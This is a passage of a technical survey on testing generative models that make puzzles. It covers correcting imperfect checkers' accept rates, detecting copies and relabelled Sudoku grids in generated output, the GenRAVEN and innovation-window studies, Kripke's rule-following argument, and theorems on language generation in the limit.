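Suppose a checker accepts 98% of valid puzzles and 20% of invalid ones. If it accepts 80% of a model's puzzles, the share that are valid is (0.80 − 0.20) / (0.98 − 0.20), or about 77%. In a batch of 1,000 puzzles, about 769 would be valid. The checker would accept about 754 of those and 46 of the 231 invalid ones, for a total of 800.

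The correction is small here, but it depends heavily on *f*. The table keeps the measured rate at 0.80 and *s* at 0.98.

| Share of invalid puzzles accepted (*f*) | True rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82% |
| 0.20 | 77% |
| 0.50 | 63% |
| 0.70 | 36% |

A checker can also make a generator look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. It overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%. If *s* and *f* are equal, the checker accepts valid and invalid puzzles equally often, so the measured rate cannot be corrected to give the true one.

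#### Measuring *s* and *f*

To estimate the two rates, someone has to label a sample of puzzles as valid or invalid by a more reliable method, usually careful human review. The estimate of *s* is the share of the valid puzzles that the checker accepts, and the estimate of one minus *f* is the share of the invalid ones that it rejects (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026). These estimates are uncertain. With 1,000 checked puzzles, 100 puzzles labelled valid and 100 labelled invalid, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.83 for the true rate in the example.

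The labelled puzzles should come from the generator under test, because a checker's error rates depend on the kinds of mistakes in the puzzles it checks. If the invalid puzzles are made by randomly altering valid ones, the checker might accept only 5% of them, since a panel with nine objects instead of five is easy to spot. If the generator's own mistakes are mostly off by one, the same checker might accept 50% of its invalid puzzles. With a measured rate of 0.80, the true rate is 81% if *f* is 5%, but 63% if *f* is 50%.

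*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports differences of this kind. The language model Mistral Large graded two other models' answers to the same biology questions. The difference *s* − *f*, which measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.382 for Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.094 for Gemma 3's. The correction divides by this difference, so at 0.094 an error of one point in the measured rate moves the estimate by almost 11 points. In one comparison, using the same *s* and *f* for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

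Lee and colleagues show that *s* and *f* from one set of answers can be used for another if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler's results show that this condition can fail. The condition is especially doubtful for a generator trained to satisfy its checker, because the training rewards an invalid puzzle as much as a valid one if the checker accepts it. The tester would have to label a new sample after such training.

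Labelling the generator's own puzzles takes more work as the generator improves. If 77% are valid, a reviewer has to label about 430 to find 100 invalid ones, and if 98% are valid, about 5,000. The correction estimates how many puzzles are valid but doesn't identify which ones. In the batch of 1,000, the 800 puzzles that the checker accepted would still include 46 invalid ones, and anyone who wanted to use the puzzles would need another way to find those.

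## How to tell whether a generated puzzle is new

A valid puzzle is evidence that a model has learned a rule only if the model didn't take the puzzle from its training data. Suppose the training data include the running example, (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 5), drawn with small grey triangles. A puzzle the model makes could relate to the training data in at least five ways:

| Kind of puzzle | Example | What the model needs |
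|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same nine panels | Memory of the puzzle |
| Relabelled copy | The same panels with squares in place of triangles | Memory of the puzzle, and a substitution |
| Recombination | (1, 2, 3) from this puzzle, with (4, 5, 6) and (6, 7, 8) from two others | Memory of rows, and of which rows belong together |
| New instance of a trained rule | A number progression made of rows that aren't in the training data | The rule, or something that works like it |
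| Instance of an untrained rule | A progression in size, when every progression in training was in number | A relation that carries over to another attribute |

Whether a generated puzzle is a new instance or a recombination depends on which features the tester compares. If each panel holds one to nine objects, there are only seven three-panel rows in which the count rises by one each time. A model will soon have seen them all, so every later puzzle is a recombination if the tester compares only counts. A row can easily be new if the tester also compares each object's shape, size, colour and position, because there are then far too many possible rows for the training data to cover.

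### Copies that look different

A program can find exact copies by comparing puzzles cell by cell, but this misses relabelled ones. These two small Sudoku grids differ in all 16 cells:

```
1 2   3 4        4 1   2 3
3 4   1 2        2 3   4 1

2 1   4 3        1 4   3 2
4 3   2 1        3 2   1 4
```

Changing 1 to 4, 2 to 1, 3 to 2 and 4 to 3 turns the left grid into the right one. Sudoku's rules only require certain digits to differ, so renaming the digits never breaks them. A model that had memorized the left grid could therefore produce the right one without having learned the rules. In a nine-by-nine grid, renaming the digits gives 362,880 versions of a single grid (9 × 8 × 7 × ... × 1).

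A program can catch these copies by renaming the digits in every grid so that the top row reads 1 to 9, and then comparing the grids. Swapping two rows that run through the same blocks, or reflecting the grid along a diagonal, also keeps it valid. There are 3,359,232 such rearrangements, and combining them with the renamings gives about 1.2 trillion. To account for all of them, a program can apply every rearrangement to a grid, rename the digits each time, and keep the version that comes first in numerical order. Two grids are versions of each other if this procedure gives the same result for both. Counted this way, the 6.7 × 10²¹ completed Sudoku grids reduce to about 5.5 billion.

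Disguised copies are a practical concern because researchers make them on purpose. *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (2026) describes a benchmark of 32,000 puzzles. To make those with up to 23 clues, the program takes puzzles from an existing collection, applies changes of this kind and adds clues where needed. A model trained on that collection would have seen versions of these puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) guards against this problem by splitting its Sudoku data so that no such change turns a training puzzle into a test puzzle.

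Puzzles can also share a design without being copies. *Toward a Universal Characterization of Sudoku Puzzle Difficulty* (2025) finds that in a set of 300 hard Sudokus, 81% have their clues in exactly the same cells as another puzzle in the set. One layout occurs in 36 puzzles, which the publisher spread over all five difficulty levels. If those levels are right, the 36 can't all be the same puzzle with its digits renamed, because renaming the digits doesn't make a Sudoku harder.

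With matrices, the rule determines which changes are harmless. Exchanging two sizes throughout a puzzle preserves "constant size" but usually breaks a progression in size. Turning triangles into squares never affects a rule about number. A copy detector for matrices therefore has to take the puzzle's rule into account. For puzzles such as programming problems, nobody has a complete list of harmless changes, so testers rely on judgement. In AutoCode, o3's novelty ratings barely correlated with the experts' ratings.

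### The GenRAVEN study

Wang and colleagues checked generated matrix puzzles for both validity and copying in a 2024 study. In their dataset, GenRAVEN, one of 40 rules governs all three rows of each puzzle. They held out five rules and trained the models on the other 35, with 4,000 puzzles per rule in most experiments.

The puzzles are encoded as numbers. Each of the nine panels has nine places, and each place holds three integers for an object's shape, size and colour, or three −1s if it is empty. The models therefore don't have to recognise or draw images, so blurred shapes can't complicate the results as they did for GenVP.

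Unlike GenVP, these models received no rule to follow. There were two families of them:

- A diffusion model starts from random numbers and adjusts all of them together, over many steps, until they form a puzzle. Wang and colleagues rounded the results to whole numbers.
- An autoregressive model fills the 81 places one after another, choosing each object in light of those already placed, much as a language model writes text.

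The checker is an ordinary program that looks for a rule that holds in all three rows. It works directly from the integers, so it can't share the generator's mistakes in the way GenVP's rule reader can.

The best diffusion model, SiT-S, produced a puzzle with one rule across all three rows 70.9% of the time. The best autoregressive model, GPT2-M, did so 34.6% of the time, although it had twice as many layers. Diffusion models also did better when Wang and colleagues compared models of the same size.

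Wang and colleagues suggest that errors build up in an autoregressive model because it can't change an object it has already placed. If each of the 81 choices had a 1% chance of being an error, only 44% of puzzles would be free of errors. A diffusion model can change any part of the puzzle until the end. They didn't test this explanation.

The two families also failed on different rules. The diffusion models rarely made puzzles in which a logical relation governs a set of shapes, sizes or colours. Under one such rule, if the first panel has circles and triangles and the second has triangles and squares, the third must have circles and squares. The autoregressive models did better on those rules but very badly on rules about number and position, including the one in the running example. An overall score of 70.9% or 34.6% therefore averages over rules a model produces often and rules it hardly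 ever produces.

### Copying and coincidence

Wang and colleagues compared 800,000 puzzles from DiT-S, another of their diffusion models, with its training data. They found no matching puzzles or even matching rows, which also rules out copies with the rows in a different order.

The researchers then compared rows on one attribute at a time, and at most 0.9% matched. This comparison would catch many relabelled copies, because a row whose triangles had become squares would still match on size and colour. It would miss a copy whose objects had moved to other places in their panels.

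The figure of 800,000 overstates the evidence because it covers puzzles from the whole of training, and the early ones would have been too disordered to match anything. DiT-S is also not the model that scored 70.9%, though Wang and colleagues report similar copying results for their other diffusion models.

GPT2-M copied some of its training data. After training, 4.1% of the puzzles and 14.9% of the rows it generated were in that data. A copied puzzle always passes the rule checker, so about an eighth of its consistent puzzles were copies.

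For single panels, the order was reversed, with 34.0% of DiT-S's panels matching a training panel against 26.8% of GPT2-M's. Small parts often match by coincidence, so the higher rate doesn't mean that DiT-S copied more. A panel with one object can take only 6,300 forms (nine places, seven shapes, ten sizes and ten colours). A large training set will contain most of them, so even a model that wasn't trained on it would often produce matching panels.

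Wang and colleagues made a control set of 4,000 puzzles per rule to measure how often generated puzzles match existing ones by chance. The models never saw these puzzles, so any match with them must be accidental. Matching the training set more often than the control set is a sign of copying. DiT-S matched both about equally often, which Wang and colleagues call "benign" memorisation. GPT2-M's match rates for the two sets rose together at first but diverged after about 250,000 training steps.

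For a small enough family of puzzles, a tester can calculate the expected rate of coincidence. If a generator picks evenly from all valid puzzles, then

expected share of matches = number of different training puzzles ÷ number of possible valid puzzles

There are seven possible rows in which the count rises by one, so a three-row matrix with this rule can have 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 different sets of counts. If the training data contain 100 of them, a perfect generator will repeat one about 29% of the time. A tester who treated every repeat as a failure would penalise the generator for following the rule correctly.

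#### Near copies

The control set also helps with puzzles that are almost copies. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, proposed a test that uses distances instead of exact matches:

1. For each generated example, find the distance to the nearest training example.
2. Do the same for fresh examples from the same source as the training data.
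3. Pair each generated example with each fresh one, and count how often the generated one is farther from the training data.

The share should be about half. If it is well below half, the generated examples are too close to the training data. Meehan and colleagues point out that a model can copy in one region and produce poor output in another, and that the two errors can cancel out in the total, so they divide the examples into regions and test each region separately. Puzzles can naturally be divided by rule, since a model might copy its arithmetic puzzles but generate new progressions.

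Without such a comparison, a distance is hard to interpret. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (2025) reports, as a sign of novelty, that ten rule-following pictures were each more than 0.3 from the nearest training picture. Whether 0.3 is large depends on how far apart two unrelated pictures with the same rule usually are. It also depends on how distance is measured. The two small Sudoku grids above are as far apart as possible when distance is the number of differing cells, but renaming the digits first makes them identical.

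### What GPT2-M could do with an unfinished puzzle

A model can evidently copy some of its output and still apply many of the rules. Wang and colleagues had models complete 50 unseen puzzles for each rule, and counted an answer as correct if one rule then held in all three rows. GPT2-M succeeded 62.4% of the time, and it can't have recalled these puzzles whole because they were new to it. This result casts doubt on the paper's view that GPT2-M's copying and low consistency are signs that autoregressive models lack understanding of the rules.

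The diffusion models did worse at completion. DiT-S got 45.2% with the twisted diffusion sampler, which works on many candidate answers at once and gives more weight to those that fit the given panels. It got 26.1% with Repaint, a simpler method that holds the given panels fixed while the model fills the gap. The trained network was the same in both cases, so the 19-point difference came from the method and not from what the network had learned. A still better method might raise the score further.

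Each model tended to be better at completing the rules that appeared more often in its new puzzles. The correlation across the 40 rules was 0.84 for DiT-S and 0.59 for GPT2-M, where 1 would be a perfect match. Wang and colleagues infer that a similar mechanism may serve both generation and completion. But a model could follow a rule perfectly and still seldom produce it unprompted, which would weaken the correlation.

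Copying may also help to explain why GPT2 models got better at completion but made fewer consistent puzzles from scratch as the training set grew. Wang and colleagues leave the cause open. A small training set may be easier to memorise, and memorised puzzles are always consistent, so part of the higher score with little data may have come from copying. Comparing only the puzzles that weren't copies would test this.

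### Learning first, copying later

Later work by the same first author suggests that the diffusion models' clean record on copying in the GenRAVEN study depended on when Wang and colleagues stopped training. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (Wang, Finn and Liu, 2026) measured when a model learns a rule and when it starts to copy. Most of the training examples are six-by-six pictures of black and white cells, divided into groups. The rule, called parity, is that every group has an even number of black cells.

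With 4,096 training pictures, the time their diffusion models took to learn the rule rose steeply with the size of the groups:

| Cells in each group | Training steps before 90% of pictures were valid |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 |
| 3 | About 10,000 |
| 4 | About 100,000 |
| 6 | Not reliably reached |
| 9 or more | Not reached in 1,000,000 |

Copying began at about the same time whatever the rule. The researchers date it from the step at which 10% of a model's pictures are copies, and fit this formula for one of their diffusion models, where *N* is the number of training pictures:

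steps before copying ≈ 35 × *N*^1.14

For 4,096 pictures, this gives about 460,000 steps. Between learning the rule and starting to copy, the model makes pictures that are both valid and new, a period that Wang, Finn and Liu call the innovation window. If a rule takes too long to learn, copying starts first and there is no such window. More data can create one by delaying the copying. The model failed to learn the rule for groups of six from 1,024 or 2,048 pictures but learned it from 4,096 or more, though not in every run.

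An autoregressive model of similar size went through the same stages much faster. By the corresponding formula, copying starts at about 6,700 steps for 4,096 pictures, and a few thousand steps later almost everything the model produced was a copy. This agrees with GenRAVEN, where GPT2-M copied and DiT-S didn't. But diffusion models also copy if they train long enough on few enough examples, so a finding of no copying applies only to one model at one point in its training.

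*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports the same pattern for a diffusion model trained on sequences from an artificial grammar. With 256 training examples, the model's output became valid only as the model came to copy those examples, but with more than 4,096, it produced valid new sequences before it began copying. Until copying began, two models trained on separate sets of examples also learned nearly the same thing, which they couldn't have done by memorising their own examples.

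Exact matches give a late warning of copying. Wang, Finn and Liu found that even the valid, new pictures moved closer to the training data before the model began copying. A test like the one by Meehan and colleagues could detect this drift while the number of exact copies was still close to zero.

Parity is XOR extended to more cells, so the slow learning of large groups is consistent with the GenRAVEN diffusion models' trouble with logical rules. The number of cells doesn't fully explain the slowness, because a rule that fixed the total number of black cells among all 36 took only about 1,000 steps to learn.

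#### New wholes from old parts

Wang, Finn and Liu report that nearly all the new valid pictures were recombinations. When groups had up to 12 cells, most of the valid groups the models produced were already in the training data. But at these sizes, there were almost no new valid groups to make. There are 2,048 valid groups of 12 cells, and the 4,096 training pictures contain 12,288 groups, so almost every valid group appears in training. With 18 cells, there are 131,072 valid groups and training covers only about 6% of them, but the models didn't learn the rule at that size. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that had learned the rule would also make new groups.

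Theory gives a reason to expect recombination. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) note that a diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly would only reproduce training examples, so new images must result from falling short of that objective. They studied networks that adjust each part of an image based only on its surroundings, and found that these build images as mosaics of small patches from different training images. Their formulas closely predict individual outputs. Such a network gets each area right but can still draw a person with the wrong number of limbs.

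This kind of mixing wouldn't be enough to make a matrix puzzle. Three familiar panels placed side by side rarely obey a rule, so a model that makes new, consistent rows must also have learned which panels go together. DiT-S seems to have learned this, since it never produced a familiar row even though its panels were often familiar. In general, it is still unclear what diffusion models learn before they begin to copy their training data. Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that the field should make this its main question.

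#### Relabelled copies of small Sudokus

Wang, Finn and Liu trained diffusion models on 4,096 completed six-by-six Sudokus. Many of the grids the models made were valid and new, but a grid counted as new if it didn't exactly match any training grid, so a training grid with its digits renamed would have counted as new.

There are 28,200,960 valid grids of this size, and a perfect generator would exactly match a training grid about once in 7,000 attempts. Each grid has 720 versions with the digits renamed, so there are only 39,168 different grids if those versions count as the same. The training data cover about 10% of these, so a perfect generator would match one about 10% of the time. A tester who counts renamed versions as matches would therefore have to use 10% as the baseline. A match rate of 10% would be no evidence of copying, but 40% would be strong evidence.

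### Rules kept out of training

An instance of a rule the model never trained on would be the most impressive kind of novelty in the table at the start of this section. If "constant shape" were one of GenRAVEN's held-out rules, a model that had learned "constant" as a relation might still produce an instance of it, but nothing in 35 separately learned rules would lead a model to do so.

No model produced a puzzle that followed a held-out rule in all three rows, though some single rows did follow one. This would be expected if those rows followed the rule by accident. If a single row follows a rule by chance 1% of the time, all three rows will follow it in one puzzle in a million.

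These results don't establish whether the models learned relations that transfer or only a set of rules, because the models weren't asked for the held-out rules. Training rewards a model for producing puzzles like those it has seen, and none of those had a constant shape as its rule. The program that made the training data also checked whether the other attributes happened to follow a rule and replaced them if they did, so held-out patterns should have been missing even as accidents. A model that had learned the relation perfectly, and also learned which puzzles occur in the training data, would still produce no held-out patterns.

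In the completion task, the first two rows show which rule the model should follow. The diffusion models scored at or above chance on held-out rules, and at least as well as GPT2. This is weak evidence of some transfer, which the generation test could not have detected.

A better test of generation would be to request a puzzle that follows a rule held out of training. For example, a tester could train GenVP without the "constant shape" rule and then request a puzzle that follows it. Basioti and colleagues left out one constant rule and reported how well GenVP solved puzzles that used it, but this doesn't show whether GenVP could generate them.

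Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, studied transfer directly, but tested recognition instead of generation. Two of them had worked on GenRAVEN, and they again held out five of 40 rules, repeating the experiment with 15 random choices of the five. Each network saw a sample row and had to pick which of two other rows followed the same rule. All four types of network beat chance on rules they had never trained on. On questions that 25 people also answered, the best network, SCL, was wrong 26.8% of the time and the people were wrong 27.0% of the time. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

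The test is stricter than those in the older datasets. Shang and colleagues point out that RAVEN has no test with entirely new rules. PGM holds some rules out of training, but its test puzzles can combine them with familiar rules, so a solver can use the familiar rules instead.

The networks recognised arithmetic rules much more accurately than logical ones on the attributes they had trained on. On held-out attributes, three of the four types of network did worse with arithmetic than with logic, and SCL did about equally badly with both. A network can therefore learn that sizes and colours add up along a row without learning addition as a relation it can apply to other attributes. A generator with the same limitation could still make any number of new, valid arithmetic puzzles using the attributes in its training data.

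## Why valid new puzzles do not single out one rule

Suppose a tester asks a model for matrices in which the number of objects follows a progression, and in every matrix the model makes, the number rises by one along each row. In these puzzles, a progression can also rise by two or fall by one or two. The model's puzzles are all valid and may all be new, but the model may have learned only the narrower rule "rises by one".

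With one to nine objects in a panel, seven different rows rise by one, five rise by two, seven fall by one and five fall by two. If the three rows of a matrix must share the same step, progression allows 7³ + 5³ + 7³ + 5³ = 936 different sets of counts. This model can produce 343 of them. Checking the puzzles one at a time would not reveal that the other 593 are missing.

The model might instead know the whole rule but favour plain examples, as Beger and colleagues saw language models do. Asking for a falling progression would help distinguish these explanations. But the answers will still fit more than one rule however many requests the tester makes, and a well-known argument in philosophy starts from this fact.

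### Addition and "quaddition"

The argument comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and this version follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum you had done before fits quus as well as plus, and if you meant quus, you should have answered 5.

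The sceptic grants you a perfect memory and full knowledge of your own mind. The question is therefore what makes it true that you meant one function and not the other, rather than how you could find out which one you meant. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that Kripke presents this as Wittgenstein's problem without endorsing it.

One can easily write a quus-like rule for matrices, such as "the number of objects rises by one, unless a panel would then need more than nine, in which case every panel has five". If the layout has room for only nine objects per panel, no puzzle in that format can distinguish this rule from "the number of objects rises by one".

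Even if you learned a general instruction for adding, not a list of sums, the sceptic can ask what you meant by the words in that instruction. Stating a rule in a request to a model raises the same problem, because the word "progression", or the code that stands for it, could have a deviant meaning for the model.

Another reply appeals to dispositions, meaning what you would say if someone asked. On this view, you mean addition because you would answer any sum correctly. The encyclopedia lists three problems with this:

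- Some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, so a person's dispositions run out while addition goes on.
- People make systematic mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If dispositions fix the meaning, that person means some other function and has answered correctly.
- A disposition determines what you *would* answer, whereas a meaning determines what you *should* answer.

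Simon Blackburn answered the first problem by arguing that a person may be disposed to add numbers they will never be given, just as a glass is fragile even in places it will never reach, such as a distant star. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would be the same object near the star, while a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers.

The first problem is much smaller for a puzzle generator, because a matrix format allows a limited number of puzzles and a tester can request as many as time permits. The problem of mistakes remains. If one in a hundred of a model's rows looks like (3, 4, 6), the model may be applying "rises by one" with occasional slips, or it may be applying a stranger rule perfectly.

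On Kripke's own proposal, we say that Jones means addition when Jones's answers agree with ours often enough, especially on easy sums. Critics, including Boghossian, argue that this still relies on facts about whether people comply with a norm, which are the kind of facts the proposal gives up. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models. They accept that a shared practice determines which answers are correct, but argue that it doesn't show what ability produced them. In a matrix test, the researchers' definition of progression makes (3, 4, 6) a mistake, but it doesn't show whether a model that makes no mistakes has learned that definition or a narrower one.

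A tester can ignore rival rules that differ from the stated ones only on puzzles outside the format. Other rivals, such as "only ever rises by one", differ on puzzles within the format, and the tester can choose requests that expose them. But the sceptic is right that a finite set of successes can't show that *no* rival remains.

#### Real boundaries and accumulating slips

Some trained models behave rather like someone who means quus. Barman and colleagues report that models trained on addition are nearly perfect on numbers as long as those they saw in training, but their accuracy collapses on longer ones. Six published techniques for fixing this increased the length at which the models fail, some by a lot, but none removed the limit.

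Barman and colleagues also tested models on a rule stated in the prompt, a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit from the right, with a carry. The models had to write out every intermediate step and then the sum. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of those 90. Its accuracy fell to 39% at 35 digits, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to zero.

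The two declines probably have different causes. If a model makes errors at a constant rate per digit, its accuracy at 35 digits should be its five-digit accuracy raised to the seventh power. For Qwen this is 48%, not far above the actual 39%, so accumulated errors could account for most of its decline. For Llama it is 25%, but the actual accuracy is zero, which suggests that its method fails altogether on long numbers. A falling score is therefore not enough to show that a model has a different rule, and the tester also has to check whether the score falls further than accumulated errors would explain.

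A model can also find the right rule but fail to apply it correctly. In another of their tests, models had to turn a word problem into a formula and then use the formula on new quantities. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then got 181 of those 191 right with ordinary quantities, but only 90 when the team extended the range of the numbers.

### Generating without identifying

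Kripke argued that examples leave the rule undetermined. In theoretical computer science, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* that a learner can eventually produce valid new examples of a language even when it has no way to identify the language.

A language here is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the valid puzzles under one rule. The proof concerns a game:

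1. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list known to the learner. The list may be endless, as long as its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Such a list is called countable.
2. The adversary shows the strings of that language one at a time, in any order, leaving none out for ever. It never shows a string from outside the language.
3. After each string, the learner responds. In *identification*, it names a language on the list. In *generation*, it produces a string that the adversary hasn't shown yet.
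4. The learner gets no feedback. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its responses are right.

E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that identification is impossible even for some simple lists of languages. Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which lists allow it, and few do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable list, provided each language on it is infinite.

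Arithmetic progressions show how both can be true. Let each language be a set of integers with a constant step between neighbours. Some of these sets start at some number and increase forever, like 7, 10, 13, .... Others continue forever in both directions.

The adversary can prevent identification by starting with 0, 1, 2, 3 and continuing upwards. The learner must eventually guess "upwards from 0 in ones", because otherwise the adversary can keep counting upwards forever and make that the right answer. Once the learner guesses it, the adversary shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "upwards from −1", which it must do for the same reason. The adversary then shows −2, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so the right answer is the two-way progression, but the learner makes a one-way guess infinitely often and so never settles on it.

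Generation is easy on the same list. Suppose the numbers so far are 7, 10 and 16. The gaps are 3 and 6, so the step must be 1 or 3. The table shows some of the languages that remain possible.

| Possible language | Contains 19? | Contains 4? | Contains 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwards from 7 in threes | Yes | No | No |
| Upwards from 1 in threes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both directions in threes | Yes | Yes | No |
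| All whole numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The learner adds three to the largest number so far and outputs 19, which is in every language that fits the examples. It can continue with 22 and 25 without determining whether the progression also runs downwards. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the set of strings that all the fitting languages share the *closure* of the examples, and a generator that stays inside it can't make a mistake.

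The model at the start of this section might be doing something similar. If its training examples all rose by one, it could safely keep making puzzles that rise by one, whatever else "progression" covered.

#### When no answer is safe

For some lists, the closure contains nothing new. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of progressions with a finite number of exceptions added. However many examples the learner has seen, all of them might be exceptions, so no further number is certain to belong. The learner can still succeed by adding the gap between the two largest numbers to the largest. This works because the exceptions eventually run out, and from some point on the two largest numbers both come from the progression.

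The general proof needs a method that works for any list. Keeping the first language on the list until an example contradicts it, and then moving to the next, can fail. If "all whole numbers" comes before "even numbers" and the even numbers are the right answer, the method never reaches them, because no example will ever contradict the larger set.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method considers one more language at each step. Among the languages that fit the examples so far, it keeps only those that lie inside every earlier language that also fits, so the kept languages are nested. From some step on, the true language is always among them, because any earlier language that doesn't contain all of it eventually fails to fit an example. The innermost kept language is then either the true language or a part of it, so any string from it is valid.

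The learner never detects that it has reached this point. Staying safe can also narrow the range of what it generates, since the innermost language may be a smaller and smaller part of the true one.

A tester who studies a model's puzzles is in a worse position than this learner. The tester has to identify whatever rule the model has, using the puzzles as positive examples of it.

### How much of a language a generator covers

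In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a generator can have full breadth without invalid output. In their version of the game, the examples are random draws from the true language, and the generator must eventually be able to produce every string in it that it hasn't seen, and nothing else. They proved that this is impossible for most lists of candidate languages, for a large class of generators that includes those that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

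In the arithmetic case, after 0, 1, 2 and 3, the output of a generator with full breadth must exclude −1 if the progression starts at 0 and include it if the progression runs both ways. A generator that gets this right for every number has in effect identified the progression. More generally, anyone who could look up exactly which strings such a generator can produce could compare them with the languages on the list and find the match. Full breadth would therefore solve identification, which is impossible for most lists.

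Researchers have since asked how much breadth is possible short of this. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy of tasks, with generation at the bottom, identification at the top and various degrees of coverage between them. Many proposed definitions of coverage are equivalent to identification or close to it. Density is a less demanding measure. If the language is all positive whole numbers and the generator produces the even ones, the output has density one half.

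In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) put the strings of the true language in a fixed order and measure density as the share of the first *N* that the generator ever produces, as *N* grows. The original method of Kleinberg and Mullainathan can have a density of zero, because it may produce strings that become ever rarer in the language. Kleinberg and Wei proved that a better method always reaches at least one half, up from the one eighth they had shown earlier. No method can guarantee more than half, because even if the generator knew the language, the adversary could show about every other string before the generator got to it, and strings already shown don't count.

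A generator can reach this density without knowing the language because each new example may make more strings safe. If the step is one and −100 appears, every number from −99 upwards must belong to the progression, and the generator can go back and fill in those it had avoided. Kleinberg and Wei also showed that if the adversary reveals only a part of the language with a density of 40%, the generator can still guarantee a density of 20%.

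#### Holes in the coverage

A set can cover a large share of a language overall and still have large gaps. For example, we can remove from the positive whole numbers a run of 11 starting at 1,024, a run of 12 starting at 2,048, and so on, with each run one longer and starting twice as far along. The share removed shrinks towards zero, but the gaps get longer without limit. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) use a set of this kind in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* to explain why they turned to lower Banach density, a stricter measure that requires good coverage in every sufficiently large stretch of the language. The set with gaps scores zero on this measure.

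By this measure, a generator cannot always reach one half. For some lists, every generator that eventually avoids errors must leave arbitrarily large stretches almost empty, so a narrow generator is not necessarily badly designed.

*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), a later paper by the same pair, determines how much local coverage is possible. When the strings lie along a line, each language has its own best value, anywhere from zero to one half, and a single generator can achieve the best value for every language. When the strings lie in two or more dimensions, as when a system represents each text by several coordinates, such a generator may not exist. A generator that does best if one language is the true one may have to do worse if another is, so its designer has to decide which languages matter most.

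Memory also affects coverage. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues showed that a generator can succeed on every countable list while remembering none of its past examples, if it may answer with a whole set of strings and no example repeats forever. But on the hardest list of five languages, such a generator can only guarantee that it will keep returning to a density of one sixth. The guarantee rises to one third if the generator may store one example of its choice, to one half with two, and to full coverage with three. Remembering only the most recent examples doesn't help, however many it remembers, because an adversary who chooses the examples can fill the gaps between informative ones with uninformative ones.

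### Where the comparison with puzzles breaks down

These theorems don't directly describe a network that learns matrix puzzles. The lists of rules are short, with 29 triples in PGM and 40 rules in GenRAVEN. Gold showed that identification in the limit is possible for every finite list. A learner choosing between "rises by one" and "any progression" can assume the narrower rule until it sees a value fall.

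If the list of possible rules is finite, some fixed number of examples is always enough to generate new valid strings, but no fixed number is sure to be enough to identify the rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that an adversary choosing the examples can show a thousand strings of even length and leave open whether odd lengths are allowed.

In practice, no adversary chooses the training data. If a program picks evenly from the 936 progressions, the chance that 20 of them all rise by one is about one in 500 million. A model trained on such data has ample evidence that progressions can fall. If it never produces a falling one, the cause is how it learned or how it generates.

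A model that makes puzzles on request also gets more than positive examples. GenVP, for example, was trained on rule labels and spoiled puzzles. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a learner that sees strings from both inside and outside the language can generate valid strings with full breadth for every countable list of languages.

The figure of one half doesn't apply to puzzle generation either. It comes from a setting in which an adversary competes with the generator for strings and uses up half of them, and a puzzle generator has no such competitor.

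The theorems could also make generation look easier than it is, since they guarantee success only after some finite number of examples. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) shows that no program can calculate a sufficient number for context-free languages, even for a list of two languages. Context-free languages are a standard class that includes the grammars of most programming languages. For regular languages, which are simpler, the number needed can be very large. With three languages over two symbols, each described by a machine with ten internal states, the paper's general guarantee takes effect after 2^1000 examples. The paper also constructs families of languages for which the number of examples needed grows almost as fast as the guaranteed number.

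The difference between generating valid strings and identifying their language does carry over to puzzles. Producing valid new strings forever doesn't require knowing which language they come from, so a long run of valid puzzles isn't by itself evidence that a model has learned the whole rule.

### Valid next steps without the right map

Experiments with sequence models, which produce their output one step at a time, show the same gap in trained networks. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) call such a model *sound* if it never continues a valid sequence with an invalid step, and *complete* if it can produce every valid sequence. The model that only raises numbers by one is sound but incomplete, while a program that fills panels at random is complete but far from sound.

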